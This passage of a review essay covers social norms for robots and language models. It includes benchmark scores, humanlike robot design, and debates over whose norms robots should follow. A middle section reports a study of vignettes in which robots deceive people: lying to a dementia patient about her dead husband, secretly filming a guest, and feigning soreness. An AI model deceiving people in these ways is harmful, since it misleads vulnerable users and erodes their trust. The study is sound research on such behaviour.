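People didn't fully agree about the remaining scenes either. Depending on the norm, 31% to 65% of answers named only the predicted object, and many others named it along with another object.

A program generated 9,000 variants of the 51 scenes by changing details such as the objects and the room, with 1,000 variants for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. The researchers tested 12 models, most of them small and all now old. They first gave the models a description of each scene, then added a version in formal logic, and then a list of the norms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

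| Model | Description | Description and logic | Description, logic and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

Abrams and colleagues infer that the models lack strong knowledge of unstated norms but can follow norms they are given. The evidence supports the claim about following given norms well, at least for the better models. It is less certain that the models lack knowledge of unstated norms, because a model that chose a different mug may have made the same choice as many of the human participants. The list of norms contained the ones the researchers had used to create the scenes, so giving it to the models also revealed which of several reasonable readings counted as correct.

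### Reversing the rules of a household

The reversed rules in *LUDIUS* test whether a model can follow stated rules that go against custom. In 100 of the benchmark's 750 scored episodes, a simulated household robot helps a family celebrate Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the model receives the family's rules in advance. The share of these episodes that the models passed varied widely:

| Model | Episodes passed |
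|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 37% |

In one of the 11 reversed episodes, the robot had to serve children before elders. Seven models took part, giving 77 combinations of model and episode. The analysis included 57 in which the model had passed under the original rules, and in 56 of these it also passed under the reversed rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, handed an elder something with both hands or with one, depending on which the rules required. In the single failure, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory, so it may not have been following the original custom.

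This result suggests that a robot can follow an unusual household's rules if someone writes them down, which is encouraging for inventories. But the test left out combinations in which models had failed the ordinary version, so 56 out of 57 is not their success rate with unfamiliar rules. GPT-4o contributed only one combination. The episodes also cover a single simulated family, and real relatives may not state their rules so clearly.

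*LUDIUS* suggests that inventories can also serve as training material. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on data that included invented stories about robots, some developed from NormBank situations. Its pass rate in the Seollal episodes rose from 35% to 54%. The training data came from many other sources too, so the improvement can't be credited to NormBank alone.

### Comparing models with people on robot behaviour

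InterSocialBench tests language models against what people want from a robot, while the tests described so far use rules that researchers chose or wrote. Xu and colleagues gave their scenes to seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each model answered every scene 16 times, each time as a different personality. The researchers then compared each model's most common answer for each scene with the human respondents' answers.

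| Method of choosing | Matched the person's first choice | Person found it appropriate | Person found it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| All seven models together | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol matched 41% of people's first choices without seeing any of the human answers. Because people disagree with each other, even a program that always gave the most common human answer to each scene would match only 49.1%, about eight points more.

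The objections matter more for norms. If a robot made 50 such choices a day, its user would object to about six, which is more inappropriate behavior than people would accept from a guest. The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately wrote many scenes in which considerations conflict.

Models are also a poor way to measure how much people disagree. After adjusting for the number of answers, Xu and colleagues found that people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per scene, while the models gave between 2.06 and 3.46. Giving a model 16 personalities evidently did not make its answers as varied as those of a group of people. All seven models also chose quiet companionship or staying nearby more often than people did, in 17.9% to 32.6% of their choices compared with 15.4% of people's.

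A designer who surveyed simulated patients could therefore find a consensus that doesn't exist. Suppose half the real patients on a ward want the robot to chat and half object. If nearly every simulated patient preferred a quiet robot, the designer might record a norm against conversation and deprive half the ward of company they would enjoy.

Xu and colleagues cite research by Wachowiak and colleagues, who compared language models with people across several studies of human-robot interaction. They found that agreement depended on the task, so results for one kind of question may not hold for another.

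### What models can do for an inventory

Language models are most useful for suggesting norms to ask people about, especially prohibitions, which people recognize more easily than they recall. A model could propose a hundred things an assistant should not do on a hospital ward, and nurses could judge each one. Missing norms are a more serious problem than bad suggestions, which the nurses will reject, so designers should still ask people to name norms themselves, particularly norms that apply only to machines.

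Models can also draft ratings of how appropriate each action is. These drafts are somewhat reliable for human conduct in familiar American settings but less so for robots, since the models sometimes chose actions that people rejected. None of these studies compared models' estimates of deontic force (whether an action is suggested or required) with people's, so the people on the ward should still make that judgment.

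Designers can estimate how many mistakes a draft contains by having people check a random sample. Suppose a model fills in all 4,000 cells of the ward inventory, and the staff check 200 of them and reject 20. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.04

The full inventory would then probably contain between 240 and 560 mistakes. The sample doesn't show where the rest are, and checking only the cells on which several models disagree would miss the mistakes the models share. The staff should therefore judge every cell in which a mistake could do real harm, such as those about medication, cameras and entering rooms. For minor courtesies, they can use the model's draft until somebody on the ward corrects it.

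## Using norm data to design humanlike robots

Designers have to choose a robot's face, voice and manner of speaking long before it enters a ward or a home, and these choices can affect which norms people apply to it. A robot with eyes and a friendly voice may lead people to expect manners they would not expect from a motorized trolley. Designers who know what people demand can include features that help the robot comply and leave out those that would mislead. If patients insist on knowing when a camera is running, for example, the designer can put a visible shutter over the lens.

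Collecting the norms early is useful because engineers can change a robot's software quickly, but its body takes much longer to redesign (Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, 2021, *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*).

### What a robot's body leads people to expect

Dennler and colleagues assembled pictures of 165 existing social robots and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in three studies, with 382, 803 and 805 participants. The first study collected familiar things that people thought each robot resembled. The second measured social expectations, such as how warm and competent the robot seemed, and the third measured how well people expected it to perceive, move and handle objects. Every robot appeared on a white background beside a hand or a human silhouette for scale, so the answers reflect only the robot's body. This limits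 how useful the answers are for studying norms, which depend on the robot's setting and role.

A single feature can raise expectations that the designer never intended. Dennler and colleagues note that people may expect a robot with a grasping arm to gesture with it, and a robot with eyes on a screen to see even if it has no camera. Such beliefs probably affect which norms people apply to a robot, because people are more likely to demand something of an agent if they think it can do it. For example, a patient who falls in front of a robot with eyes will probably expect it to fetch help.

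In a talk summarized in Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), Malle divided human likeness into three parts, which are the body (such as arms and legs), facial features (such as a head and eyes) and surface look (such as skin and eyelashes). A designer can therefore give a robot some of these features without the others, such as arms without a face or eyes without skin.

### Appearance and moral judgment

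In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz, Forlizzi and Voiklis examined whether a robot's looks affect how people judge it morally. They used the runaway mine train scenario again, this time with a picture of either a mechanical or a humanoid robot. People blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the train on its track than for diverting it. They blamed the humanoid robot more for diverting the train, which is closer to how people judge a human. In *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance* (2016), Malle and Scheutz suggest that certain features trigger such responses reliably and perhaps inevitably. If they are right, a designer who adds a humanlike head to make a robot seem friendly will also change how people judge its mistakes.

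People who read only the word "robot" seem to imagine a mechanical one, so the norms they report may not hold for a humanoid. Researchers who want norms for a particular robot should show people a picture of it.

The effect may not be reliable, because even the difference between humans and robots in this dilemma was small and didn't always reappear in later studies. Detecting an effect of appearance half as large as that difference would require about four times as many participants.

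According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, researchers in Helsinki found that people considered decisions by humanoid robots less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a plain robot, which doesn't fit the 2016 result. Participants read about a similar dilemma faced by a human, a plain robot, a somewhat humanoid robot called iRobot or a very humanlike one called iClooney. If people judged robots more like humans the more human they looked, they should have judged iClooney most like the human.

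One explanation is the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become eerie when they look almost but not quite human. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* compared "creepy" robots with "nice" ones. In its first study, which used photorealistic pictures, people condemned a creepy robot more than a nice robot or a human for sacrificing one person to save several. But people approved of the creepy robot more when it followed a moral rule instead. The effect of an eerie face therefore depended on what the robot chose to do, so a designer can't predict people's reactions from human likeness alone.

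All of these experiments measured how people evaluated a decision, which is indirect evidence of a norm. A direct test would show one group a mechanical robot and another a humanoid, and ask both whether the robot announcing itself at a patient's door is "suggested", "expected" or "required". A robot's looks could plausibly change what people demand of it in everyday situations, but these experiments don't establish that.

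### False humanlike signals

Humanlike features can also deceive. The philosopher John Danaher distinguished three types of robot deception, and researchers at George Mason University, the University of Virginia and Brown tested how people react to each. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave 498 online participants one of three stories:

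- In external state deception, the robot misrepresents the outside world. A home-care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago.
- In hidden state deception, the robot conceals something it can do. A cleaning robot in a rented holiday house films a guest, who has no idea that it can record.
- In superficial state deception, the robot appears to have an inner state that it lacks. A shop robot helping a worker, Anita, to carry a couch says that it will be sore tomorrow. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

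Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to 100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the behaviour was deceptive at all.

| Robot's behaviour | Approval | Deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Films the guest secretly | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
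| Pretends to be sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the lie and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. Their explanations suggest why. When asked how they would justify the lie, 58% gave a reason the researchers had identified in pilot testing, either preventing harm or sparing Maria's feelings. Only 27% gave such a reason for the soreness, nearly all of them saying that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Another 23% said that nothing could justify the soreness, and 36% said the same of the secret filming. People therefore seem to accept some deception by robots if it serves a norm they consider more important.

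On average, people approved of the lie, but their opinions varied widely. The standard deviation was 59.4, and it would have been 100 if half had totally approved and half had totally disapproved. A designer shouldn't read the average as general permission for care robots to lie.

Each type of deception also appeared in only one story, so other details may explain the ratings. The filming took place in a house where a guest was staying, and people would surely object to a hidden camera there even if no robot were involved. When the robot pretended to be sore, someone else had to do the heavy lifting. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the stories differed in more than the type of deception, and suggest that the outcome may have affected how people judged the pretended soreness. A robot that says "ouch" to make a child laugh might get a much better rating. Nobody rated a human who did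 the same things, so we can't tell from this study whether people hold robots to a special norm of honesty about feelings or would be just as annoyed with a human.

The secret filming also raised the question of whom the norm binds. Of the 161 people who read that story, 111 said that the owner or manager of the house had also behaved deceptively, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, at least three-quarters of participants blamed only the robot. Rosero and colleagues compare the filming with a real case reported by *MIT Technology Review*, in which test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures of people at home, including someone on the toilet, that ended up on social media. The manufacturer said that those people had agreed to the recording, but consent buried in a user agreement evidently did not meet the norm that people had in mind.

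Milder displays of emotion seem to bother fewer people. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports a long-term field study in which older adults met a robot that showed emotion. The researchers deliberately kept the deception slight. In interviews, 21% of participants said the robot was emotionally deceptive and 79% said it wasn't. However, everyone who considered it deceptive scored medium or high on attachment to it. A display that seems harmless in a short test may therefore matter more to people who have grown fond of the robot, who are also the people it could most easily mislead.

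### What people expect of a role

People also expect different things of robots in different jobs. Huang and Moore (2023), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, asked 68 people, most of them British, what a talking robot should be like in six roles. The table gives the average rating for each role, on a scale from 1 ("the least") to 5 ("the most").

| Role | Humanlike look | Humanlike voice | Warmth | Competence |
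|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum receptionist | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Companion at home | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Home carer | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Language teacher | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Waiter | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Financial adviser | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

In every role, people wanted the robot's voice to be more humanlike than its looks. Preferences for voice differed significantly between roles, mainly because of the language teacher role, while preferences for looks did not. A plausible reason is that students copy a teacher's pronunciation.

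These are early results from a small sample with no hospital role, and participants were describing an imaginary robot. They also disagreed with one another, with a standard deviation of 1.3 for the home carer's voice. Huang and Moore caution that a large mismatch between voice and looks might seem uncanny. Even so, the survey gives designers little reason to assume that a caring role calls for a humanlike face.

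Expected warmth is also only a preference. To find a norm, researchers would have to ask what people would count as unacceptably cold.

### What a robot should say when it refuses

A robot that follows norms will sometimes have to refuse a request, and people have views about how it should do so. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied requests that a robot both shouldn't and probably couldn't carry out. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone asks a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant watched three of the nine possible requests and, for each, chose among four refusals.

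| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| The act would be wrong and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |

In 89% of their choices, people wanted the robot to say that the act was wrong. A robot that mentions only its limitations may imply that it would have thrown the coffee if it had been able to. People were evenly divided on whether the robot should mention its limitations as well. Some thought that this weakened the moral point, while others wanted to know what the robot could do or thought that mentioning limitations would discourage further requests.

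The preference did not depend on how wrong or difficult the act was. By Hanson and colleagues' calculation, the choices were about 7,000 times more likely if the severity of the request made no difference than if it did. This overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the 291 choices as independent although each person made three. Participants also considered all the requests fairly wrong, including the one with the empty cup, and they already knew what the robot could do. People who don't know the robot's limits might find information about them more useful.

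*Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) presents evidence that a robot should refuse more bluntly when a request is more serious, objecting gently to a minor breach and firmly to a grave one. The genders of the robot, the person making the request and the person judging the exchange also affected reactions. Designers should be careful with the gender finding, since matching people's expectations of how a female-sounding robot ought to refuse could reinforce a stereotype.

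A robot can also undermine a norm before it decides whether to refuse a request. Jackson found that when a robot asks for clarification without considering whether the request is acceptable, people may become less inclined to apply the norm themselves. Suppose a visitor on the ward asks for a patient's chart and the robot replies, "Which patient's?" The question implies that the robot would hand over the chart once it knew the name. The robot should check whether the request is permissible before asking for details.

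The right tone for a serious refusal is harder to choose. Malle and Scheutz argue that people expect members of a community to show appropriate concern or outrage at a violation, so a coldly stated moral judgment could upset them. But a robot that says it is outraged claims a feeling it doesn't have, as the shop robot did when it claimed to be sore. A designer can reduce this conflict by having the robot show seriousness by speaking firmly and describing the harm, though neither study tested whether people find this sufficient.

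### A design case: a robot carer at home

Most norms researchers have elicited for robots concern homes, so a home-care robot is a better worked example than the nurse-assistant robot. Suppose a designer is building one for Ruth, a fictional 82-year-old American woman who lives alone and has a good memory. The robot will vacuum, carry things, call for help in an emergency and remind her to take her medicine.

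The designer starts with existing data on people's views of robots in similar situations, including Li and colleagues' household survey and the ratings Tjomsland and colleagues collected for a simulated living room.

| Draft norm | What people said | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Don't film people without their knowledge | Approval of −74.6 for secret filming, from −100 to 100 | Holiday rental |
| Don't pretend to have bodily feelings | Approval of −39.3 for pretending to be sore | Shop |
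| Enter the bathroom without knocking in an emergency | 5.35 out of 7, against 4.32 for knocking first | Home, American answers |
| Give an honest opinion when asked about clothes | 5.40 out of 7, against 3.94 for a tactful remark | Home, American answers |
| Vacuum away from people | More appropriate at a greater distance | Simulated living room |
| Say why a request is wrong when refusing it | 89% of choices | Videos of a small robot |

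This is only a draft, because none of the questions was about Ruth's situation and the numbers come from different scales. The designer would next run the generation and detection tasks with older people and home carers, and have them rate the strength of each norm. The designer can then base the robot's design on the norms that the results support.

People didn't want a home-care robot to look very human, so the designer chooses a plain head with two simple eyes and no skin or hair. The camera goes behind the eyes, so the robot sees from where it appears to see. A shutter closes over both when the camera is off, which lets Ruth check at a glance whether the robot can see her. A microphone could still record behind the closed shutter, which would make the face as misleading as the cleaning robot's, so the microphone needs its own signal and switch.

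Designing the robot's hardware for use in the bathroom can bring two norms into conflict. Ruth will probably want the camera off, but people want the robot to come in during an emergency. The designer could give her a call button or a fall sensor that takes no pictures, so the robot could help without watching her.

Preferences for a home carer's voice varied, with an average near the middle of the scale. The designer therefore starts with a clear voice that Ruth can't mistake for a person in the next room, and lets her choose another.

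*Expressed emotion.* The robot should seem reasonably warm without claiming to feel anything. If Ruth has skipped lunch, it can say, "You haven't eaten today. Shall I call your daughter?", but it shouldn't say that it has been worried sick. If a box is too heavy for its arm, the robot can say so, but it shouldn't complain of a sore back. A cheerful tone is probably acceptable, since few of the older adults in the field study considered a mildly emotional robot deceptive. The designer should ask Ruth about it again after several months, when she may have become attached to the robot.

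*Refusals.* Ruth's nephew wants to hold a party and asks the robot to give her two extra sleeping tablets. The medicine dispenser is locked until ten o'clock. If the robot mentions only the lock, the nephew may come back at ten. It should say, "I won't give Ruth extra tablets, because they could harm her." If he persists, it can add that the dispenser is locked, since people were divided about including such information. If he asks it to vacuum while Ruth naps, a gentler reply is enough, such as "Ruth is asleep. Shall I vacuum when she wakes up?"

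The evidence behind these choices is uneven.

| Design choice | What the evidence supports | What the designer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain face | People preferred little human likeness in a home carer | Simple eyes won't make Ruth expect too much |
| Camera shutter | People condemned secret filming | Ruth will notice the shutter and trust it |
| Adjustable artificial voice | Preferences were moderate and varied | An artificial voice prevents confusion with a person |
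| No claims to feelings | People disapproved of one robot that pretended to be sore | They would also object to pretended worry |
| Refusals that name the harm | Viewers preferred refusals that gave a moral reason | The wording also works on the person who made the request |

The last step is to collect norms again, because people reported the earlier ones for a different-looking machine. The designer shows a picture of the finished robot to a new group of older people, shows another group a version without a face, and asks both what the robot can do and what it should do. If only those who saw the face expect the robot to comfort Ruth when she cries, the designer must either make it able to respond suitably or simplify the face.

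### Whether humanlike looks mislead people or help them

Critics of humanlike design argue that it leads people to expect more than a robot can do. Ruth might tell a robot with an attentive face about her chest pain and assume it understood how urgent this was. Dennler and colleagues warn that when a robot fails to meet high expectations, people are disappointed and therefore less likely to adopt it. They also warn against setting expectations too low, because people then assume the robot is useless.

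The argument for humanlike robots is that people already know how to read a body. If a robot turns its head towards a door before moving, a patient in the corridor can guess where it will go without learning what a set of coloured lights means. Dennler and colleagues similarly argue that a robot's body can help people guess how to interact with it, much as a computer "desktop" helps people because its files and folders behave somewhat like those on a real desk.

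Both arguments can be right because they apply to particular features, not to human likeness as a whole. A head that always turns before the robot moves makes the robot more predictable. If the head turns at random to make the robot seem lively, people will guess wrong. Eyelashes may make a face more appealing, but they don't help people predict what the robot will do next.

The critics have the stronger case against realistic skin, sympathetic expressions and talk of feelings, since these suggest an inner life that the robot lacks. The case for heads, eyes and arms depends on whether the feature matches something the robot can do. Designers can test whether a feature helps people predict the robot's actions by stopping a video just before the robot acts and asking viewers what will happen next. If viewers guess no better with the feature than without it, predictability is not a reason to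 include it.

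## Whether robots should follow the norms people report

The design for Ruth's robot assumed that a robot should do what people say they want from it. Norm inventories in general rest on the same assumption, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Elicitation shows what a community expects of a robot.
2. A robot that works among people should do what its community expects.
3. The robot should therefore follow the elicited norms.

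Malle and colleagues come close to stating the second step in their 2019 paper on norm competence. They write that no human community can exist without norms, and that robots that enter human societies "must therefore behave in norm-conforming ways as well". But a community that needs norms can still be better off without some of the ones it has. In the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues add that norms serve the community as a whole, and that robots that ignore them will probably not benefit people, may cause damage and won't earn trust. Some experimental evidence supports the point about trust, since people in the Waterloo scavenger hunt trusted the norm-breaking robot less. However, people might also trust a robot for following a bad norm, so the argument still depends on the norms being good.

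### Whether elicitation shows what people expect

The first premise fails if people misjudge what their community accepts. Suppose researchers ask 20 nurses whether their colleagues expect a robot to page a nurse during her lunch break when a patient has a minor request. Sixteen say yes, because they believe their colleagues look down on anyone who takes a full break, but only six of the 20 want the robot to do this. A robot that followed the reported expectation would interrupt lunches that most nurses would rather finish. It would also help sustain the norm, because nurses would take each page as evidence that their colleagues believe in working through lunch.

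Researchers can detect this kind of pluralistic ignorance by comparing the nurses' anonymous opinions with the results of Krupka and Weber's coordination game, but the designer must still decide which answer to use. As long as the nurses believe their colleagues disapprove of breaks, a nurse whose break the robot doesn't interrupt may worry that they will blame her for the unanswered call. The hospital could show the nurses the results and ask again a few weeks later, when some may have stopped defending a norm they now know is unpopular.

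Another problem is that most people who have answered questions about robot norms were judging stories, pictures or videos of robots they had never lived with, so their answers are partly predictions of what they would want. A patient might say she wants a robot to check on her every hour, then change her mind after two nights of broken sleep.

Surveys can also miss people who have to deal with a robot but don't use it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites research by Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti on delivery robots in public spaces, which often require spontaneous "accommodation work" from construction workers, service workers and passers-by. A survey of delivery customers would not show what a street cleaner demands of a robot that blocks her cart every morning.

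Malle and colleagues can reply that they never meant the starting norm base to be a final catalogue. This answers the problem of inexperience well if somebody pays for a second round of questions once people have lived with the robot. Until then, the first premise holds only in a weaker form, because the inventory records what people think they will expect of the robot.

### Whether a community's expectations are a good guide

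Even a perfect survey would not establish the second premise. Philosophers who criticize the idea of norm-following robots have listed seven problems with it: pluralistic ignorance, biased norms, paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and norms that the technology itself changes. More generally, they argue that people follow norms because others expect them to, which doesn't make the norms good.

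An inventory is biased if it treats one group's customs as everyone's. Suppose a hospital asks its staff what a receptionist robot should do, and they say it should ask visitors to uncover their faces. The robot would then ask a woman in a niqab to remove it, although nobody who wears one took part in the survey. A broader sample would help, but it wouldn't settle which group's norms the robot should apply to which visitor. Lena Fiedler describes this dilemma in *What's appropriate?!* for a robot in a Berlin park. If the robot addresses everyone formally in German, it imposes one group's manners on all the others. If it adapts to each person, it might speak German to elderly women but assume that a person of colour speaks English, which could be racist even if the designers meant well.

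Paternalism arises when experts choose norms for other people's good and a robot enforces them. For example, a panel of doctors might decide that a home-care robot should not bring its user, Ruth, a second glass of sherry, even though she has a good memory and is entitled to decide for herself. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) treats machines as tools that extend a person's will, and argues that a person may require one to violate a norm if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. Under this rule, Ruth could have her sherry. But her nephew could meet both conditions when he asks the robot to give her extra sleeping tablets, so the rule must also require that the risk fall on the person giving the order.

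Letting users vote avoids paternalism but allows a majority to overrule everyone else. If 21 of 40 care home residents want the robot to say grace aloud before dinner, the other 19 have to listen every evening. A designer could adopt only norms that at least 80% of people support, but this would not exclude a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. Most white Americans supported racial segregation for much of American history, and a robot waiter that followed the norms of white customers in Alabama in 1950 would have refused to serve Black customers at the same counter.

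The usual reply is that rights and law should override majority expectations. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, describe a conception of justice, based on the philosopher John Rawls, in which everyone has an equal claim to the same basic rights and liberties. A designer who accepts this conception would make the robot serve everyone equally, whatever the majority expects. This is the best answer to the case of the waiter, but it works only if the designer relies on rights that don't depend on local law, because Alabama law required segregation in 1950. Law can also be badly suited to robots. According to Fiedler, current rules allow robots in traffic to use sound only for warnings, so a robot on the street needs a special permit to say "hello".

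### Norms that outlast people's support

Communities sometimes keep following a norm after they have decided to abandon it, because the old way is easier. The critics call this a path of least resistance. For example, hospital staff might sincerely support equality between men and women, yet recommend a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female voice for one that comforts patients. If the designer swapped the voices, some staff might find the robots irritating without knowing why.

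Malle and colleagues suggest that their norm-learning game could help people notice such contradictions. When the program asks about inconsistent feedback, the teachers could discuss their biases with the rest of the community. A hospital could test for bias about voices by having half the teachers hear a plan in a male voice and half in a female voice. If they called the same interruption "helpful" in one voice and "rude" in the other, the staff could discuss that difference. No study has yet shown that the game helps people notice contradictions. It also can't expose a prejudice that people hold consistently, because their answers wouldn't contradict each other.

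Other norms go out of date. A greeter robot could have offered visitors its hand in January 2020, but by April, during the COVID-19 pandemic, this would have alarmed them. Malle's group expects robots to keep updating their norms, but the right speed is hard to choose. Suppose a robot using the updating rule of Sarathy and colleagues starts out certain that people want to shake hands and then meets only refusals. If existing information has a weight of 0.8, the value falls below 0.5 after four refusals, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Four members of one family with colds could therefore lead the robot to abandon the norm. With a weight of 0.98, it would take 35 refusals, which would be too slow in a pandemic.

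A robot can't tell from observation alone that a norm has changed, because the first people to abandon it look just like people breaking it. When a norm changes suddenly, a hospital should be able to switch it off in its robots directly. Detecting slower changes, such as in how formally staff dress or address one another, requires regular surveys.

### Norms that robots create

Robots can also change the norms that researchers are trying to measure. Patients on a ward with a nurse-like robot have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses not to leave patients alone with it for too long. Both groups may come to treat these adjustments as ordinary good manners, even if they preferred the ward without the robot.

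Some researchers want to create new norms deliberately. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024) proposes using social observation and conformity to establish norms of helping robots, and reports a randomized experiment in a realistic simulation on whether watching others encourages people to help. Such norms might make deliveries more reliable, but they would also give the delivery company free labour. If researchers later surveyed residents, they might find that people expect one another to free a stuck robot. The company could then cite this expectation as a reason to build robots that ask for help, even though it had created the expectation.

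Measuring norms before the robot arrives would at least show what has changed, but to judge whether the change is for the better, people must decide what they value about the old norm. For example, nurses might be glad that patients now ask a robot for water but sorry to lose the conversations they had while patients drank it.

### Whose norms developers build in

A robot built without a norm inventory would still follow norms, because its developers would have to decide how it speaks, when it interrupts and whom it obeys. They would probably rely on their own sense of what is proper. Tanqueray and Larsson's conference observations and three developer interviews give some idea of how this happens.

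The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, was the only law or guideline the three could name as informing their work. One joked that it was the reason for a button on his robot, but he didn't know what the button was for. Another said she tried out her solutions on colleagues, which became more common during the pandemic. She compared her responsibility to a doctor's, except that doctors have strict rules to guide them.

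Developers who needed outside advice tended to approach powerful institutions. One team building a robot for children in hospital asked medical professionals what was needed and then showed them the prototype, although it also asked the children what they thought. Other developers tried to challenge existing norms, such as by making a robot that answered back when people abused it. The study drew on only three interviews and one online conference, so it can't show how common these practices are, but it does show how a robot can end up with the norms of a laboratory or a hospital's management without anyone choosing them.

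*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) reports discussions with members of the public about wellbeing robots. One participant asked why robots are always white and whether the style of their eyes follows "white or western norms". Another asked whether the robot's voice was gendered or racialized. An inventory based on a survey of the community would have its own biases, but outsiders could check who took part and what they said, which they can't do when developers rely on intuition.

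### Designing from values or justice

Fiedler argues that robots should behave justly and equitably rather than simply reflect existing norms, some of which are oppressive. She discusses two methods for this. The first, by Brey and Dainow, was originally meant for AI in general and builds six values into the design process: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability.

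The second comes from Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024), in *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*. They want engineers to work with particular disadvantaged communities on robots that expand what people are able to do and be. They use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, which includes bodily health, play and affiliation (living with others and being treated with respect). They reviewed ten years of papers from the field's main conference and found that most of the research was not explicitly motivated by such capabilities.

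This approach raises the question of who gets the robot, which norm inventories leave out. Zhu and colleagues give the example of electronic smartboards, which helped pupils learn but went mostly to well-funded schools and so increased inequality. A teaching robot could follow every classroom norm and still increase inequality in the same way. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) similarly points out that a robot that treats everyone alike may still be unfair if only some groups are welcome where it works.

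However, values alone don't determine what a robot should do at Ms. Jones's door. To respect her privacy, the robot could knock and wait, announce itself through the door, or stay out while she has visitors. Which of these she would find respectful depends largely on the ward's customs and her own wishes, so the designer has to ask about both.

The justice approach also depends on what people say. The first of its five principles is to listen to a community's struggles, concerns, desires and preferences, and Zhu and colleagues stress that communities value the ten capabilities differently. Engineers can therefore encounter pluralistic ignorance or a dominant majority, just as survey researchers can. As a safeguard, the approach also requires engineers to examine the structural conditions, such as race, gender and income, that limit what people feel able to ask for.

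People also disagree about what justice requires. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka distinguish six conceptions of it in Western thought. They find that the framework of Zhu and colleagues requires an equitable distribution but does not specify a basis for it. The table applies the six conceptions to an invented case in which two patients call a ward's only robot at the same time.

| Conception | Whom the robot helps first |
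|---|---|
| Capitalism | The patient who has paid for faster service |
| Socialism | The patient who needs help more |
| Fundamental rights | Whoever comes first under a rule that treats all patients equally and that all may help decide |
| Utilitarianism | Whichever patient's turn produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone affected |
| Communitarianism | Whoever comes first by the ward's own custom |
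| Social justice | Whoever comes first under priorities that patients from marginalized groups have helped to set |

A designer who rejects norm data in favour of "justice" still has to choose a row of the table. The communitarian row requires norm data directly, and two others require patients to help make the rule. Asking people on the ward which rule they consider fair would show the designer which choices need defending, though it wouldn't prove that those people are right.

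Designers therefore need both norm data and values, and how much weight the data deserve depends on whom the norm burdens. If nearly everyone on a ward wants the robot to lower its voice at night, the survey is reason enough to follow the norm, because doing so barely inconveniences the others. A norm that visitors must uncover their faces is no burden to most people but a heavy one to a few. The hospital should ask those few directly and not let the majority outvote them.
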